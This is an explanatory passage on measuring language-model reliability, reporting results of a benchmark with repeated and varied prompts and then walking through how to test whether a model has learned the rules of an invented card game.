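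GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 per cent of prompts correctly on one try and 97.5 per cent correctly on all four tries. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in certain prompts that it nearly always gets wrong, so repeating a prompt revealed almost nothing new. Its score fell to 92.4 per cent only when it had to answer all four versions correctly.

Mistakes on different versions, by contrast, were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 per cent chance of answering a prompt correctly four times in a row. If its results on the four versions of a task were independent, its family score would be 0.938^4, or 77.4 per cent. The actual score was 80.5 per cent. The same calculation for each of the five best models gives an average of about 83 per cent, compared with an actual average of 85.8 per cent.

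A model that lacked the skill a family tests should fail most of the versions, but models usually failed just one. Among the 12 best models, in 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any mistake, the model answered three of the prompts correctly all six times. This is better evidence of ability than the fact that nearly every model got at least one of the sixteen replies right, which is easy to do.

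Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on one variant, and 78 of the 108 replies to it were wrong. The other three prompts together produced only 11 wrong replies. The researchers had checked this family for ambiguity, so the variant may be harder for models in some way that people don't notice.

Repeating prompts is more useful with weaker models. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family scores came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

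Few of the mistakes look like a fallback on a common answer. Another language model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the wrong replies. It attributed about 8 per cent to solving the well-known version of a problem or accepting a false premise, and 73 per cent to misreading a picture. More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned longer, its family score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual tasks.

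The percentages are a poor guide to everyday reliability because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The study also has no comparable score for people, because the researchers didn't give them the variants or ask them to repeat the task. Four people tried each original prompt once. The researchers removed any prompt that fewer than three of them solved, and these people's accuracy on the prompts in the final test was 90.8 per cent. If a person had an independent 90.8 per cent chance on every attempt, they would get all sixteen right only about 21 per cent of the time. People's mistakes probably aren't independent either, so we don't know whether people would do better than the models.

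The same shortcut can also work for all the variants in a family because, unlike the car-wash and gift-card questions, they don't need to have opposite answers. A good test of a newly learned rule therefore needs both kinds of change.

### Testing a model on an invented card game

Suppose an evaluator invents a card game and gives a model the rules. The model responds with a good explanation of them and a claim to understand them. In the game, two players each show a card. The lower card wins unless both cards have the same suit, in which case the higher card wins. The evaluator also writes a second version in which "colour" replaces "suit". Hearts and diamonds are red, and clubs and spades are black.

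| Cards shown | Likely guess without the rules | Winner under the suit rule | Winner under the colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of hearts, 9 of clubs | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 of hearts, 9 of diamonds | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 of hearts, 9 of hearts | 9 | 9 | 9 |

**Removing the rules.** In a new conversation, the evaluator names the game and the cards and asks which card wins. If the model says it doesn't know the game, the evaluator asks for a guess. Higher cards win in most card games, so the model will probably choose the 9 each time. It would then be right about the two hearts without having learned anything. Like removing the documents from CL-bench tasks, this step excludes the possibility that general knowledge or a leaked copy of the game was enough. The evaluator should rely mainly on rounds that the model gets wrong without the rules.

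**Changing one rule.** The model now answers the same questions under the suit rule in some conversations and under the colour rule in others. The 4 of hearts against the 9 of diamonds makes a paired test because the winner depends on the rule. Suppose in many such rounds the model chooses the lower card 96 per cent of the time under the suit rule and 30 per cent of the time under the colour rule. Its selectivity is 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66, and its balanced score is 0.83. A fixed preference for low or high cards would give a selectivity of 0, so such a preference alone cannot explain the model's correct answers.

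The other two rounds are still useful because their winners stay the same. A model that reacts to the word "colour" by choosing the higher card everywhere would do well on the hearts and diamonds but fail on the hearts and clubs.

**The evaluator should repeat the test with different cards and wording.** A model that guesses has one chance in four of getting both halves of a pair right, and about one in a million of getting ten separate pairs right, so success on many pairs is unlikely to be luck. Asking about the same pair ten times is weaker evidence because a model often gives the same answer to the same prompt. A few repeats of each prompt are enough to find answers that vary from run to run. The evaluator should also use many combinations of cards, reword the rules, and swap the order of the cards. If the model succeeds only when the red cards come first, it has learned something narrower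 than the rule.

**The test should ask the model to use the rules as well as explain them.** The rules are in the prompt, so a good explanation may be little more than a copy. The evaluator can also tell the model that its opponent has shown the 7 of spades, and ask it to choose between the 3 of spades, the 5 of clubs and the 10 of clubs. Under the suit rule, only the 5 wins. The 3 loses because it has the same suit and is lower, and the 10 loses because it has a different suit and is higher. Under the colour rule, only the 10 wins, because all the cards are black.

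The model should also judge finished rounds and make up new ones, such as a round in which the higher card wins under one rule and loses under the other. Success on these tasks would rule out the possibility that it can only restate the rules, the kind of failure the potemkin rate counts.

A short program should work out the winners. If a model has to grade free-form answers, its prompt should include only the version of the rules that applies to the question. Otherwise, a low score might be the grader's mistake.

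People who are compared with the model should get the same written rules and questions, and they shouldn't have helped select the questions. If the model can write out its reasoning, they should have paper and enough time. Each person should see only one version of the rules, because seeing both would reveal which word matters. They should also answer the reworded questions, which the people in Kelly and colleagues' study didn't do.

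Giving people the same rounds can rule out unclear rules or excessive difficulty as the explanation. Suppose people are right about hearts and diamonds 97 per cent of the time under either rule, while the model is right 96 per cent of the time under the suit rule and 70 per cent under the colour rule. The rules are then clear enough, and the model may sometimes be treating "colour" as "suit", perhaps because suit matters in far more card games. The evaluator can check this by asking about clubs and spades, where the same confusion should produce the same mistake.
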